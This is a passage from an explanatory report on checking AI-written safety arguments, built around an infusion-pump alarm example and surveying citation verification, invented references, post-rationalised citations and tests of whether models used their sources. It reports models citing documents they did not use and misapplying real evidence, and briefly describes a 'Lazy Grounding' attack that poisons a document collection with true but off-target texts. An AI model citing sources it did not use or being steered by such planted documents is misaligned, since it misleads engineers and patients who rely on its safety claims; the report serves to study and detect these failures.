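The articles probably don't apply to the pump engineer's assistant, because a program that helps to draft a file is not part of the pump. They could apply to AI inside the pump. The original timetable for the obligations is no longer reliable. The 2024 text set start dates of August 2026 for most high-risk systems and August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone both. *Europe's AI Rules Are Changing Again* (2026), from THEMIS 5.0, a European research project on trustworthy AI, reports further changes, with new rules applying from 2 December 2026.

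### The assurance case as an explanation

Safety engineers had their own form of explanation, the assurance case, long before language models. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies in safety-critical industries have used assurance cases for more than fifty years.

The basic parts of an assurance case are claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the alarm sounds within the permitted time". Evidence is a concrete fact that supports the claim, such as a test result. An argument is the reason the evidence supports the claim. Large claims rest on smaller ones, so the case forms a tree with the main safety claim at the top and evidence at the bottom.

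Engineers often draw the tree in Goal Structuring Notation, which uses rectangles for claims, parallelograms for arguments and circles for evidence. A small hollow diamond under a claim means that its support is not yet fully developed. Ordinary prose has no such symbol, so a writer can move past a gap without the reader noticing.

The notation can also record defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail. A rebutting defeater is a counter-argument with its own support. For example, a test in which the alarm stayed silent would rebut the claim that it works. An undercutting defeater adds a fact that weakens the argument without showing that the claim is false. If the engineers tested a different version of the software, the alarm may still work, but their report no longer shows that it does.

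Under this approach, an explanation is good if its claims are clear, the evidence supports them and the argument survives criticism. It need not describe how its author came to believe the conclusion. The main standards are therefore evidential support and verifiability. The record of defeaters adds to these because it shows which objections someone has already considered.

### The pump answer as a tree

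Here is the model's answer to the question about the pump, rewritten as a small assurance case:

- Main claim: lowering the alarm threshold from 90% to 80% does not create an unacceptable risk of undetected under-infusion.
  - Argument: the risk is acceptable if the alarm works below 80% and patients can safely go without one between 80% and 90%.
    - Claim A: when flow drops below 80% of the set rate, the alarm sounds within the permitted time.
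      - Evidence: the bench-test report.
    - Claim B: patients who receive between 80% and 90% of the set rate, with no alarm, come to no serious harm.
      - Evidence: the incident log, which has no record of an injury from a late low-flow alarm.
      - Defeater: all the pumps in the log had the old threshold, which should have set off an alarm in this range. The log therefore can't show what happens when they stay silent.

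Claim B is the most important part of the safety case, but it is missing from the model's original answer, which went from a working alarm to an empty incident log to faster nurses. A reader could agree with each sentence without noticing that the update will leave a new group of patients without an alarm.

With claim B written down, the engineer can work out how large the problem might be. The biggest shortfall that the pump is designed to leave unreported doubles, from 10% of the set rate to 20%. At 10 millilitres an hour, that means up to 48 millilitres of missing drug in a day instead of 24. This may not matter much for a patient receiving fluids, but it could be dangerous for one whose blood pressure depends on the drug, and the model's answer used "acceptable" for both.

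The defeater undercuts the evidence for claim B without showing that the claim is false. The engineer can look for better evidence, such as a clinical analysis of the effect of a 20% shortfall for each drug. The company could also add a second alarm for flow that stays below 90% for several minutes. Or it could narrow the main claim and release the update only for drugs where the shortfall is harmless. Until they do one of these things, claim B should carry the hollow diamond.

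The model's third reason, that nurses will respond faster, does not belong in this tree. It would belong in a separate argument that the update's benefits outweigh its risks, where it would still need evidence. In the free-text version, it came last in a numbered list and seemed to strengthen the other two reasons.

Lists can mislead in this way because readers tend to add up the reasons. The tree shows that this argument needs both claims to be true, and the probability of two things together is never higher than the probability of the less likely one:

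P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

If the engineer is 99% sure of claim A and 70% sure of claim B, the argument can justify at most 70% confidence in its conclusion. More bench tests of the alarm won't raise this limit, which is far below the 99% required in the earlier calculation.

A tree can't show that its author thought of every hazard. This one covers only under-infusion, so it wouldn't reveal a mistake in the new software that disabled an unrelated warning. A language model can also generate a tidy tree as easily as tidy prose, including a few weak defeaters that it then answers.

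Real assurance cases are also much larger. Yu and colleagues mention that the safety case for an air traffic control system can run to more than 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers may have to search all this for the argument, and the effort can lead to superficial reviews that deal mostly with presentation. The people who write the safety case may also assume that reviewers know the system as well as they do. A reviewer who isn't told that the incident log predates the update is unlikely to write the defeater above.

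### Language models as reviewers

Reviewing assurance cases takes a lot of expert time, so researchers have tried giving part of the job to language models. Yu and colleagues rewrote established review criteria as formal rules, which also cover the problems a reviewer might find and possible fixes. They turned the rules into prompts and had four models review assurance cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing. They then scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness, and grouped the models' strengths and weaknesses by topic.

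Most of the models did fairly well as reviewers. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1, with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash behind them. But the models sometimes hallucinated, and some of their comments were too generic to help the people who had to fix the case. Yu and colleagues conclude that models can assist human reviewers but can't yet replace them. All four models are now more than a year and a half old, so current ones may well do better.

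The scores don't show whether a review missed a defect that would hurt someone. A coherent, useful and informative review might correct the wording of claim A and suggest a clearer diagram but overlook the defeater to claim B. A better test would plant known defects in sound assurance cases, then count how many the model misses and how often it objects to something that is fine. The first count corresponds to the false acceptance rate used earlier for human reviewers.

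Other researchers have used language models to generate defeaters, which seems a better use of them than asking for a verdict. The engineer can check each proposed defeater separately, regardless of how the model produced it. For example, if the model suggests that the incident log covers only the old threshold, the engineer can check the dates in minutes. A bad suggestion wastes a little time. The danger is that an engineer may read the end of the list as a sign that the update is safe. The review of 90 papers described earlier found that models tend to miss rare hazards, so a short list of defeaters is weak evidence that no others exist.

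Using the same model to draft and review the case has a similar weakness. If the model left out claim B when drafting, it may well overlook it again when reviewing. Agreement between the two outputs is therefore a poor substitute for the independent verification that EASA asks for.

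## Checking whether cited sources support the claims

An engineer who wants to verify the pump answer independently can start by checking its citation support, meaning whether each cited passage backs the claim attached to it. The pump answer has only two citations, so the engineer can check them by hand. A full hazard analysis may have hundreds, and researchers have built software to check them. Their results are the best evidence on how often models' citations support the claims, but the software also makes mistakes, which makes the figures less reliable.

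### The check, step by step

The checker begins by splitting the answer into claims that can be true or false on their own. The model's sentence about the bench test contains three: the engineers tested the new threshold, the alarm sounded, and it sounded within the permitted time. A report can support one of these claims but not the others.

The checker then pairs each claim with its cited passage. This can be awkward because writers often put one citation at the end of several sentences. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that applies such a citation to all the uncited sentences before it in that part of the text. This is reasonable, but the program sometimes marks a source as failing to support a sentence that the writer never meant it to support.

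The next step is to confirm that the source exists and opens. For a web page, software can request the address. For a company file, the engineer looks up the document number and version.

The next step is to judge whether the cited sources support the claim. *Dr.Credit* (2026), a paper on training AI research agents, uses a verifier model to score this support. The verifier must use only the supplied sources. A claim scores 2 if the sources directly support every important part of it, including the qualifiers, and contradict none. It scores 1 if they support some of it, and 0 if they support none. Suppose the claim is that the alarm times are within the permitted limit, but the bench-test report lists only the times and a separate specification gives the limit. The claim would score 1 with the report alone and 2 with both documents. The rule ignores the authority of the source, so a claim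 supported by a superseded report could also score 2.

A cited source can be relevant and still not support a claim because one word in the claim is wrong. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a Taylor series is a finite sum, with a citation to a calculus textbook. The textbook covers Taylor series but defines them as infinite sums. In a safety file, the wrong word might be "typical" where the test report has "maximum".

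Finally, the checker lists the claims that need a citation but have none. The claim that nurses will respond faster belongs on this list, and so does the verdict "acceptable", unless the reader takes the verdict as an inference from the three reasons.

Checking claims one at a time can miss errors that arise when they are combined. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) points out that sources can support every claim in a paragraph while the paragraph as a whole is false, because it mixes up different things with the same name. For example, a manufacturer might sell a hospital pump and a home pump under one brand. One report shows that the hospital pump's alarm sounds within ten seconds, and another shows that the home pump runs for twelve hours on its battery. A paragraph that combines the two describes a pump that doesn't exist. After checking the claims separately, someone still has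 to read them together to see whether they describe the same pump.

### Citation recall and precision

Researchers usually summarise the results with two measures, which became standard after *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023):

citation recall = statements that their citations fully support / statements that need a citation

citation precision = citations that help to support their statement / all citations

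A system could score well on recall or precision alone and still cite poorly. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023) notes that an answer citing every page on the internet for every statement would have high recall but low precision. An answer with one good citation and twenty uncited claims would have perfect precision but very low recall. The same paper counts a citation that partly supports a statement towards precision only if the statement's citations together fully support it and no single citation does.

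If both cited documents support the statements they are cited for, the pump answer has a precision of 2/2, or 100%. Its recall is 2/3, or 1/2 if the verdict counts as a statement that needs a source. The answer scores fairly well even though it would leave patients without an alarm. Both measures also count every statement equally, so a missing source for the main safety claim lowers recall no more than a missing source for the pump's weight.

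*On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) warns that a common automated measure of citation precision may mark two citations as irrelevant because they contain the same information. This could penalize an explanation for citing two independent tests with the same result, which a safety engineer would welcome. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, found 300 different metrics in 134 papers on this kind of text generation, but only two evaluation frameworks that more than one study had used. Two suppliers' figures for citation accuracy may therefore measure different things.

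Schreieder and colleagues also found that 43% of the papers cite whole documents, 40% cite paragraphs, and only 12% cite single sentences. A quotation or a highlighted sentence would save a reviewer with a sixty-page test report a lot of searching.

### Invented references

According to *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), a bad reference may cite a paper that doesn't exist, or cite a real paper with the wrong authors, title, year or other details. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) describes a study in *The Lancet* that found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 biomedical papers. About one paper in 2,828 contained an invented reference in 2023, and by early 2026 it was one in 277.

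Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, examined the web addresses that models cite. Across ten models and agents from three companies, between 5% and 18% of the addresses failed to open. The researchers classed a failed address as invented if the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy from any date. Between 3% and 13% of all addresses were invented by this test. The researchers regard their estimates as lower bounds, although real pages that the archive never saved would inflate them.

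Distinguishing dead links from invented ones helps a reviewer, who may be able to recover a dead page from the archive. About two-thirds of the failed links from OpenAI's deep research agent had once led to real pages. The archive had no record of any of the failed links from four other OpenAI models. Failure rates also varied by subject. In a larger test with questions from 32 fields, 17.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's healthcare links failed to open, compared with 4.0% of its mathematics links.

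Broken links in a model's citations are fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program that tests web addresses, and let them correct their own answers. The share of confirmed broken links fell below 1% for all three; for GPT-5.1, it fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. The program couldn't classify another 10 to 20% of the links, often because of paywalls or sites that block automated visitors. GPT-5 nano, a smaller model, used the program but kept proposing addresses that the program had already flagged.

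A manufacturer can do the same for private files by checking each cited document number against its own register. This check exposes invented reports, but a real report that doesn't support the claim is more dangerous because it passes.

### How often real sources fall short

Onweller and colleagues ran 14 models on 130 research questions, fetched the pages the models cited, and had a language model judge whether each page was relevant and whether it supported the claim. The table shows five of the models.

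| Model | Link opens | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

Of the 14 models, Claude Opus 4.5 had the best support score and OSS-120B the worst. With most of them, a reviewer who opens a citation and skims the page will nearly always find that it covers the right topic. A skim won't show whether the page supports the exact claim, so the reviewer has to compare the two.

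Cited sources supported the models' claims less often when the models could search more. Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on two models' use of search tools from 2 to 150 calls. GPT-5.4's support score fell from 79% to 17%, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 58%, though at least 92% of links still opened and at least 92% of pages were relevant. The researchers suspect that the models struggle to keep track of so many sources. Longer searches may also have led to more detailed claims, which are harder to support, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

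These support scores may be too low, both because the scoring rule applies a citation to all the uncited sentences before it and because the verifier may reject good citations. Leung and colleagues, who include several members of the same team, later tested eight language models as verifiers on 624 pairs of claims and citations with human-reviewed labels. The models rejected between 18% and 47% of the good citations. If a verifier rejects 30% of good citations and accepts 5% of bad ones, a system whose true support rate is 69% will score about 50%.

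The verifiers also made different kinds of mistakes. GPT-OSS-120B rejected 47% of the good citations, and its published scores imply that it accepted about 2% of the bad ones. GPT-5.4-mini rejected 18% of the good citations but accepted about 14% of the bad ones. Leung and colleagues consider the rejection of good citations the main problem because they want to use verifiers to train other models. For a safety reviewer, accepting bad citations is the more serious mistake. In this test, GPT-5.4-mini accepted about 70 bad citations and rejected about 20 good ones. The first number is larger partly because the researchers had filled the test document with errors. More expensive verifiers weren't clearly better. The most expensive cost 49 times as much as the cheapest, but the differences in their scores on factual support were within the margin of error.

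When a cited page doesn't support a claim, a reviewer should check the other sources before striking out the claim. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that many such claims had support on another page cited in the same answer. Others had support on a page that the search had returned but the answer never cited. Claims with no support on any of these pages were less accurate.

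Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced such errors to their origin in three open-source research systems. In each system, several models pass notes to one another and a coordinating model assembles the report. Citation recall was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. In AI-Q, 85% of the errors in the final reports arose at the coordinating model. Most of these were citation mistakes, such as leaving out a source that an earlier note had included, but about three in ten were claims with no basis in the notes. Nearly all of TrajectoryKit's errors were of this more serious kind. It often invented a precise statistic and cited a real source for it.

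Models that summarised one document at a time made far fewer mistakes. In AI-Q, 62% of the sampled sentences that summarised several search results at once contained an error, compared with 3.8% of the extracts from single documents. When Hirsch and colleagues gave the coordinating model these extracts instead of the notes, citation recall rose by about five percentage points. For the pump, this suggests asking the model about the bench-test report and the incident log separately, and keeping the original passages next to its summary.

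A successful citation check applies only to the answer that was checked. In *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, Pykälä and Kaski (2026) gave Google's deep research agent the same cybersecurity question ten times. The reports cited a median of 79 pages each, but a typical pair shared only one or two. The study covered only one system and one question, and a search of a company's own files would probably vary less. Still, an engineer who regenerates an assessment after checking it may have to check the citations again.

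### An expert evaluation in medicine

Most of these studies let the models search the open web. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) used a fixed collection of medical papers, guidelines, textbooks and reference articles, which is closer to a safety file. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, both now old models, each answered 200 questions with and without retrieval. Half the questions came from patients and half resembled those in the US medical licensing exam. Eighteen medical experts made 80,502 judgements about the 800 answers.

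The search fetched 16 passages for each question. The researchers had a list of statements that a correct answer must contain, and the experts counted a passage as relevant if it at least partly supported one of them. 22% of the passages were relevant, and 31% of the questions had no relevant passages. Together, the passages covered a third of the required statements.

The models then used this material poorly. GPT-4o cited 49% of the relevant passages and Llama 28%. Only 41% of the passages GPT-4o cited were relevant, and 43% of those Llama cited. These last two figures don't measure citation precision as defined above, because a cited passage might support its sentence without supporting anything on the list.

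Retrieval made the answers slightly worse. The share of GPT-4o's answers with no factual errors fell from 68% to 62%. When Kim and colleagues filtered out irrelevant passages and reworded the searches, results on harder exam questions improved, by up to 12 points for Llama. Better engineering can therefore fix poor retrieval at least partly.

The study also found that GPT-4o's statements were almost as likely to be true when the cited passage was irrelevant (95%) as when it was relevant (97%). The difference was larger for Llama, at 86% and 94%. An irrelevant citation is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4o's claim is false, but the engineer has to find another way to check it.

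The experts agreed most on whether a reference matched a passage (0.93, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), less on whether a passage was relevant (0.76), and least on whether a statement was true (0.51). Even for doctors, comparing a claim with a document seems to be more repeatable than judging the claim from their own knowledge.

### Verifiers disagree

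In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected scientific answers from four open models and ran five verifiers on the same citations. The share of citations judged unsupported depended on the verifier, ranging from about 3% with the most lenient to about 18% with the strictest.

To see why, they tested the verifiers on SciFact, a set of scientific claims and passages with human labels. They measured each verifier's recall, the share of supported citations it accepts, and its specificity, the share of unsupported citations it flags. This recall is different from citation recall. AttrScore-3B, the lenient verifier, had a recall of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.54. DeBERTa-NLI, the strict one, had 0.25 and 0.97. GPT-4o was in between, with 0.46 and 0.92.

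Suppose a safety assessment has 100 citations, of which 10 are unsupported. At these rates, the verifiers would on average produce the following results:

| | AttrScore-3B | GPT-4o | DeBERTa-NLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unsupported citations caught, out of 10** | 5.4 | 9.2 | 9.7 |
| **Supported citations flagged by mistake, out of 90** | 9.0 | 48.6 | 67.5 |
| **Total flagged** | 14.4 | 57.8 | 77.2 |

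The lenient verifier gives the engineer only about 14 citations to check, but it misses nearly half of the bad ones. The strict verifier catches almost all of the bad ones, but it flags 77 citations, most of which are fine, so the engineer might as well check all 100.

Goo and colleagues' own results show that these benchmark rates don't always hold for other material. DeBERTa-NLI accepted only a quarter of the supported citations in SciFact. At that rate it should flag at least 75% of any set, yet it flagged fewer than 20% of the citations in the models' answers, which were evidently easier for it than SciFact's. The researchers attribute most of the gap between 3% and 18% to false alarms by the strict verifiers. They are probably right, but we can't tell from the SciFact rates how much of the gap false alarms explain.

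The verifiers also flagged different citations. In a sample of 300, AttrScore-3B flagged about 13 and GPT-4o about 20, and the published agreement rates imply that only about five were the same. Goo and colleagues argue that a majority vote wouldn't solve this because it isn't anchored to human judgement.

The amount of text a verifier reads can change the result. Goo and colleagues found that cutting each source off after a fixed length made the share of claims judged unsupported several times higher, because the supporting text was often past the cutoff. Onweller and colleagues cut pages to 5,000 characters for their relevance check. If their support check used the same shortened text, that is another reason to treat its scores as too low.

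Verifiers can do better than this. In *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a test of Chinese legal research reports, a language model checked whether each source existed, whether the report represented it accurately and whether it applied to the case. The model's agreement with a legal expert was 0.82 on a scale like the one above. A company can find out how good its own verifier is only by having people label a sample of its citations.

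### Setting a threshold

Such a sample can also help the company decide how strict its verifier should be. Some verifiers score each citation from 0 to 1 for how likely the passage is to support the claim, and software flags any citation at or below a chosen threshold. On SciFact, AttrScore-3B, GPT-4o and DeBERTa-NLI were about equally good at scoring supported citations above unsupported ones, and differed mainly in the cutoff they used to separate the two.

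Goo and colleagues set the threshold with a statistical method called split conformal prediction. People first collect n citations that they know to be unsupported. The verifier scores them, and the software sorts the scores from lowest to highest. If the company will tolerate missing a share α of unsupported citations, the threshold is the score in position k:

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. With 99 known cases and α = 0.05, k is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the threshold is the 95th-lowest score. The software then flags every new citation that scores at or below the threshold.

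If a new unsupported citation does not differ systematically from the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when they are ranked together. It therefore has at least a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95, where the software will flag it. The 95% chance holds even with a mediocre verifier, though a worse one will flag more good citations.

The guarantee is an average over possible calibration samples, so an unlucky sample can produce a lower catch rate. It also applies to each citation separately. If an assessment contains ten unsupported citations and the software has an independent 95% chance of catching each, it will catch all ten only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.6).

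Stricter targets require more data. For a 99% catch rate, the formula requires at least 99 known unsupported citations. If 5% of a company's citations are unsupported, people would have to check about 2,000 citations to find that many.

The method assumes that calibration cases and new ones are exchangeable, meaning that a new citation could just as well have been one of the old ones. Goo and colleagues show that a threshold can miss most unsupported citations when this assumption is false. They set a threshold to catch 90% of unsupported citations, using claims paired with the wrong passages from the same paper. Most of these mismatches were easy to spot. On SciFact's harder cases, where the passage is about the right topic but doesn't support the claim, the same threshold caught only 37%. A threshold calibrated on the harder cases restored the 90% rate, but it flagged about 46% of the citations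 in the models' answers.

A manufacturer should therefore calibrate the method on its own safety documents. Goo and colleagues recommend labelling at least 200 citations that the system has flagged. This seems a mistake, because such a sample leaves out the unsupported citations that the verifier missed. A random sample would take more work, but it would include them.

The guarantee covers only the detection of unsupported citations. When Goo and colleagues compared their verifier's output with the correct yes-or-no conclusions of medical studies, the agreement was close to chance, which they expected because the tool checks only support. They also warn against using it as the only safeguard where safety is at stake. The incident log cited in the pump answer contains no injury from a late alarm, so a good verifier would pass that citation. The verifier would not check claim B from the assurance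 case, because the model left it out of its answer.

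## Checking whether the cited evidence was used and fits the case

A cited passage can support a claim and still mislead the engineer who reads it. The model may have produced the claim without using the passage, then cited it because the two agree. The passage may describe a different product or report a result that an expert would doubt. It may also come from the only favourable document among several.

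### Three ways to produce a citation

In many systems, the model generates each reference along with the sentence it belongs to. Others choose the evidence first and have the model write only from the chosen passages. Still others search for documents that agree with a finished answer and attach them as sources.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) describes sources attached after the model has made a claim as unfaithful by design, because the later search is unconnected to how the model produced the claim. The search might find a document that the model used, but the citation wouldn't show that the model used it. If the evidence is chosen before the model answers, the reviewer knows exactly which sources were in the prompt, though the model can still add facts from its training.

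Even when a model cites sources as it writes, it can generate a citation marker just because a passage resembles the sentence it has produced. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation, where the model answers from what it learned in training and then finds a passage to match. They define a citation as faithful if the system retrieved the passage, the passage supports the claim, and the passage had a causal influence on the claim. For example, a model that has learned that Berlin is the capital of Germany can cite a document that confirms this without having used it, and the answer looks the same either way.

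### What the 57% figure measures

Wallat and colleagues report that up to 57% of citations are unfaithful. They tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents. They used real questions from a public dataset, and a search supplied five short Wikipedia passages for each. The model first judged which passages were relevant and which to cite, then wrote an answer with citations.

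The researchers took a phrase that the model had cited, usually about four tokens long, added it to the end of a different document, and asked the question again. In one example, the model was asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky* and correctly answered Carl Weathers, citing two passages. The researchers then added the words "that Carl Weathers" to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. The model gave the same answer, but cited the Nixon passage along with the original two.

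| Where the researchers added the phrase | Answers that repeated the statement | Of these, answers that cited the altered document |
|---|---|---|
| A document from an unrelated question | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| A document the model had judged relevant but not cited | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| A document the model had cited for something else | 525 | 290 (55%) |

The 57% is therefore the share of altered documents that the model cited under the most favourable of three conditions, counting only answers that repeated the original statement. It isn't the share of Command R+'s ordinary citations that are unfaithful, since ordinary documents have no planted phrases. The model cited three documents per statement on average, so it could add a bad citation while keeping others that it may have used, as the Nixon example shows.

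Wallat and colleagues also checked whether the altered documents were as useless as intended. When the model had only the altered document, it reproduced the statement in 14 to 21% of cases, compared with at least 30% when it had documents it had originally cited. Most of the altered documents were evidently poor sources, but the researchers had expected a figure near zero and can't fully explain why it was higher.

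Results from one model on one set of questions are weak evidence for a general rate. Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) with Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller open model. They allowed exactly one citation per sentence, so the model could cite the altered passage only by dropping its original source. They also counted every answer, whether or not it repeated the planted phrase, and subtracted the rate at which the model cited the same passage without the phrase.

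When the phrase was in a passage that the model had retrieved but not cited, the rate was 14.0% on the dataset that Wallat and colleagues used, and 14.8%, 9.1% and 2.9% on three others. The lowest rate came from web pages and the rest from Wikipedia. Khan and Bhuyan conclude that nobody should quote a rate from a single collection of documents as a property of a model. They also tested three models that other researchers had trained, from the same starting point, to search for correct answers. None cited more faithfully, and one did slightly worse, probably because the training rewarded correct answers and not citations.

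Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the model may have cited the altered passage because it was following its instructions clumsily. The prompt told it to answer from the passages, and the altered one does contain words from the claim. Even so, the results show that matching words can be enough for the model to cite a passage. This could be a problem for the pump, because safety files repeat the same phrases. The test plan and the test report may both contain the words "alarm sounds within the permitted time", but only the report is evidence that the alarm did so.

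### Removing a source

The simplest way to test whether a model used a source is to take the source away. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, look for the parts of a prompt that caused a statement, which they distinguish from the parts that support it. If the model misreads a report, for example, the report caused the claim but doesn't support it. An ablation score measures how much less likely the claim becomes when one source s is missing:

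score(s) = log P(claim | question, all sources) − log P(claim | question, all sources except s)

In an invented example, the model claims that the pump's alarm sounded within the permitted time. It gives this sentence a probability of 0.60 with all the files and 0.03 without the bench-test report, so the report's score is ln(0.60/0.03), or about 3.0. Removing only the incident log lowers the probability to 0.57, so the log's score is about 0.05. The model appears to have relied on the report for this claim and hardly at all on the log.

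Now suppose that a design memo repeats the test results. Removing either the report or the memo lowers the probability only to 0.55, because the model can still read the results in the other document. Each document scores about 0.09, so an engineer who tests them one at a time will conclude that the model used neither. Removing both lowers the probability to 0.03.

ContextCite removes random combinations of sources and fits a simple model that gives each source a weight. In one example, it needed only 32 combinations for a text of 98 sentences. Removing random combinations helps when sources duplicate each other. Removing either the report or the memo would reduce the log-probability by about 1.5 on average across the random deletions, so each gets half the credit.

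Ablation is also less informative when the model has learned the cited fact in training. If a claim about the density of water cites an engineering handbook, deleting the handbook will hardly change the claim's probability, even if the model did read the page. The model can't have learned the results of an unpublished bench test in training. But it might guess that "the alarm sounded within the permitted time" for any pump on sale, so deleting the test report might hardly change that claim's probability either.

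### Altering a source

Changing a source can reveal more than deleting it, because the changed source and the model's memory then give different answers. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) takes a date or number that appears in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages, replaces it throughout the passages with a false one, and asks the question again. A model that reports the false value has used the passages, while one that repeats the original value has answered from memory. When the passages gave 1967 as the year of the first iPhone, Qwen2.5-7B answered 1967 and cited them. When they gave a false date of 1952 for the film *Smokey and the Bandit*, the same model answered 1977 but still cited three of them.

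Across six open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims that the test could classify came from memory. In the four largest models, at least 89% of the claims from memory had a citation, about the same share as for claims from the passages.

These rates depend on how the researchers alter the sources. At first, Abbas and colleagues changed the text of the passages but not their titles, so a model could read the true year in a title and seem to be using its memory. Fixing this reduced the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%. The same model also answered from memory more often when the false date was further from the true one, in 4.6% of cases when the gap was two to five years and 16.3% when it was more than a century. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that it is sensible for a model to reject an absurd date, so the test partly measures resistance to bad evidence.

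They also ran four support verifiers on the altered material and found that none could reliably tell claims from memory apart from claims based on the passages. The cited passage contradicted every claim that came from memory, so the verifiers also failed at their normal job of checking support. The researchers explain the result by saying that a post-rationalised citation agrees with its claim. That is true of ordinary documents, where a verifier would be right to pass the citation, but not of the altered ones used here.

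A model uses its memory more often for claims it has already learned. In the test, 13.2% of the claims that Qwen2.5-7B could also produce without any documents came from memory, compared with 2.9% of those it couldn't. A model couldn't produce a measured alarm time from a company's private report without seeing the report, so that claim is less likely to come from memory than a general statement about how pumps or nurses behave.

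An engineer could run this test on a copy of the pump files. Suppose the report gives an alarm time of 8 seconds and the limit is 10. The engineer changes 8 to 14 in the report, the design memo and any summary table, and asks the model again. If the model now describes the alarm as too slow, it used the report. If it still describes the alarm as within the limit, it either ignored the report or read it without comparing the alarm time with the limit. The test doesn't show which, but the engineer should distrust the citation either way.

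### Looking inside the model

Other methods examine the model's internal calculations. *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) presents an early one, MIRAGE. It finds which words of the answer depend on the documents by comparing each word's probability with and without the documents. For each of these words, it then finds the most influential parts of the documents using gradients, which measure how sensitive the model's output is to small changes in its input.

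In a test in five languages, MIRAGE agreed with human labels about 79 to 87% of the time on average, depending on its settings. But the annotators judged whether each document supported the answer and couldn't see whether the model had used it. This agreement is therefore better evidence that MIRAGE finds documents that support the answer than that it finds documents that influenced it.

Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, studied what determines whether Llama-3.1-8B adds a citation. They gave it the same question, such as one about the capital of Uganda, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. Then they copied internal values from one run into the other and checked whether the model became more likely to start a citation or to end the sentence.

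Many parts of the model contributed to the decision. An important early step matched the name in the question with the same name in the document. The model's internal representation of the answer mattered less than the researchers had expected, which suggests that citing can run in parallel with answering. They studied a single small model on one-fact questions, so larger models may work differently. If larger models work the same way, citations in the pump assessment deserve some suspicion, because nearly every document in the file contains the pump's name.

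Abbas and colleagues compared ten methods on the same claims. They scored each method by how often it rated a claim from the model's memory as more suspicious than one from the passages. Guessing would score 0.5. Methods that compare the model's probabilities at the word in dispute with and without the passages averaged 0.79. Removing one passage at a time averaged 0.61, and ContextCite, which they ran on only one model, scored 0.51.

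Even the best method isn't ready for routine use, because claims from memory are rare and at most 45% of its warnings were right. But a false warning only takes some of the engineer's time. If missing a claim from memory is five times as bad as a needless check, the warnings are worth checking if more than one in six is right. These methods also need the model's word probabilities with and without the documents, and the companies behind the leading closed models don't provide those probabilities.

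### Real evidence about something else

A model can use a source, report it accurately and still apply it to the wrong thing. In *Deceptive Grounding*, Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim (2026) studied this error in systems that answer questions about medicines. A doctor asks about one drug, and the answer presents the trial results of another drug as if they applied. Every citation is real and every figure matches its source, so the usual checks miss the error.

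In a controlled test of 13 models, failure rates under the hardest conditions ranged from 8% to 87%. Models with extra medical training were among the worst, with rates as high as 86.7%. When the researchers removed the clinical evidence that the models had been misapplying, the models stopped making this error but made things up instead. Cleaning up the search results is therefore not enough, because the model also has to detect that it lacks evidence for the drug in question.

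The error was much less common in ordinary use, appearing in 7.8% of a working system's answers on 740 drug-disease pairs and in 13.6% of those for recently approved drugs. New drugs usually have fewer published studies, which may explain the higher rate. Similarly, a new software version has almost no records, while the old version has years of them.

An attacker could exploit the same weakness. *Lazy Grounding* (2026) describes an attack in which the documents added to a collection are entirely true but answer a slightly different question, such as one about the same subject under another condition. Fact-checking the collection wouldn't expose the attack.

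Caruzzo and colleagues' remedy is to check separately whether the cited evidence is about the drug in the question. This check caught 98.7% of the errors, and 97.0% of its warnings were correct. At those rates, it would find about 57 of the 58 errors in the 740 answers and raise about two false alarms.

An engineer could list the pump's model, software version, alarm threshold and range of flow rates, then compare each cited document with the list. The incident log does not fit the case because its pumps had a 90% alarm threshold. This comparison reveals the most serious flaw in the language model's answer, which the support check missed.

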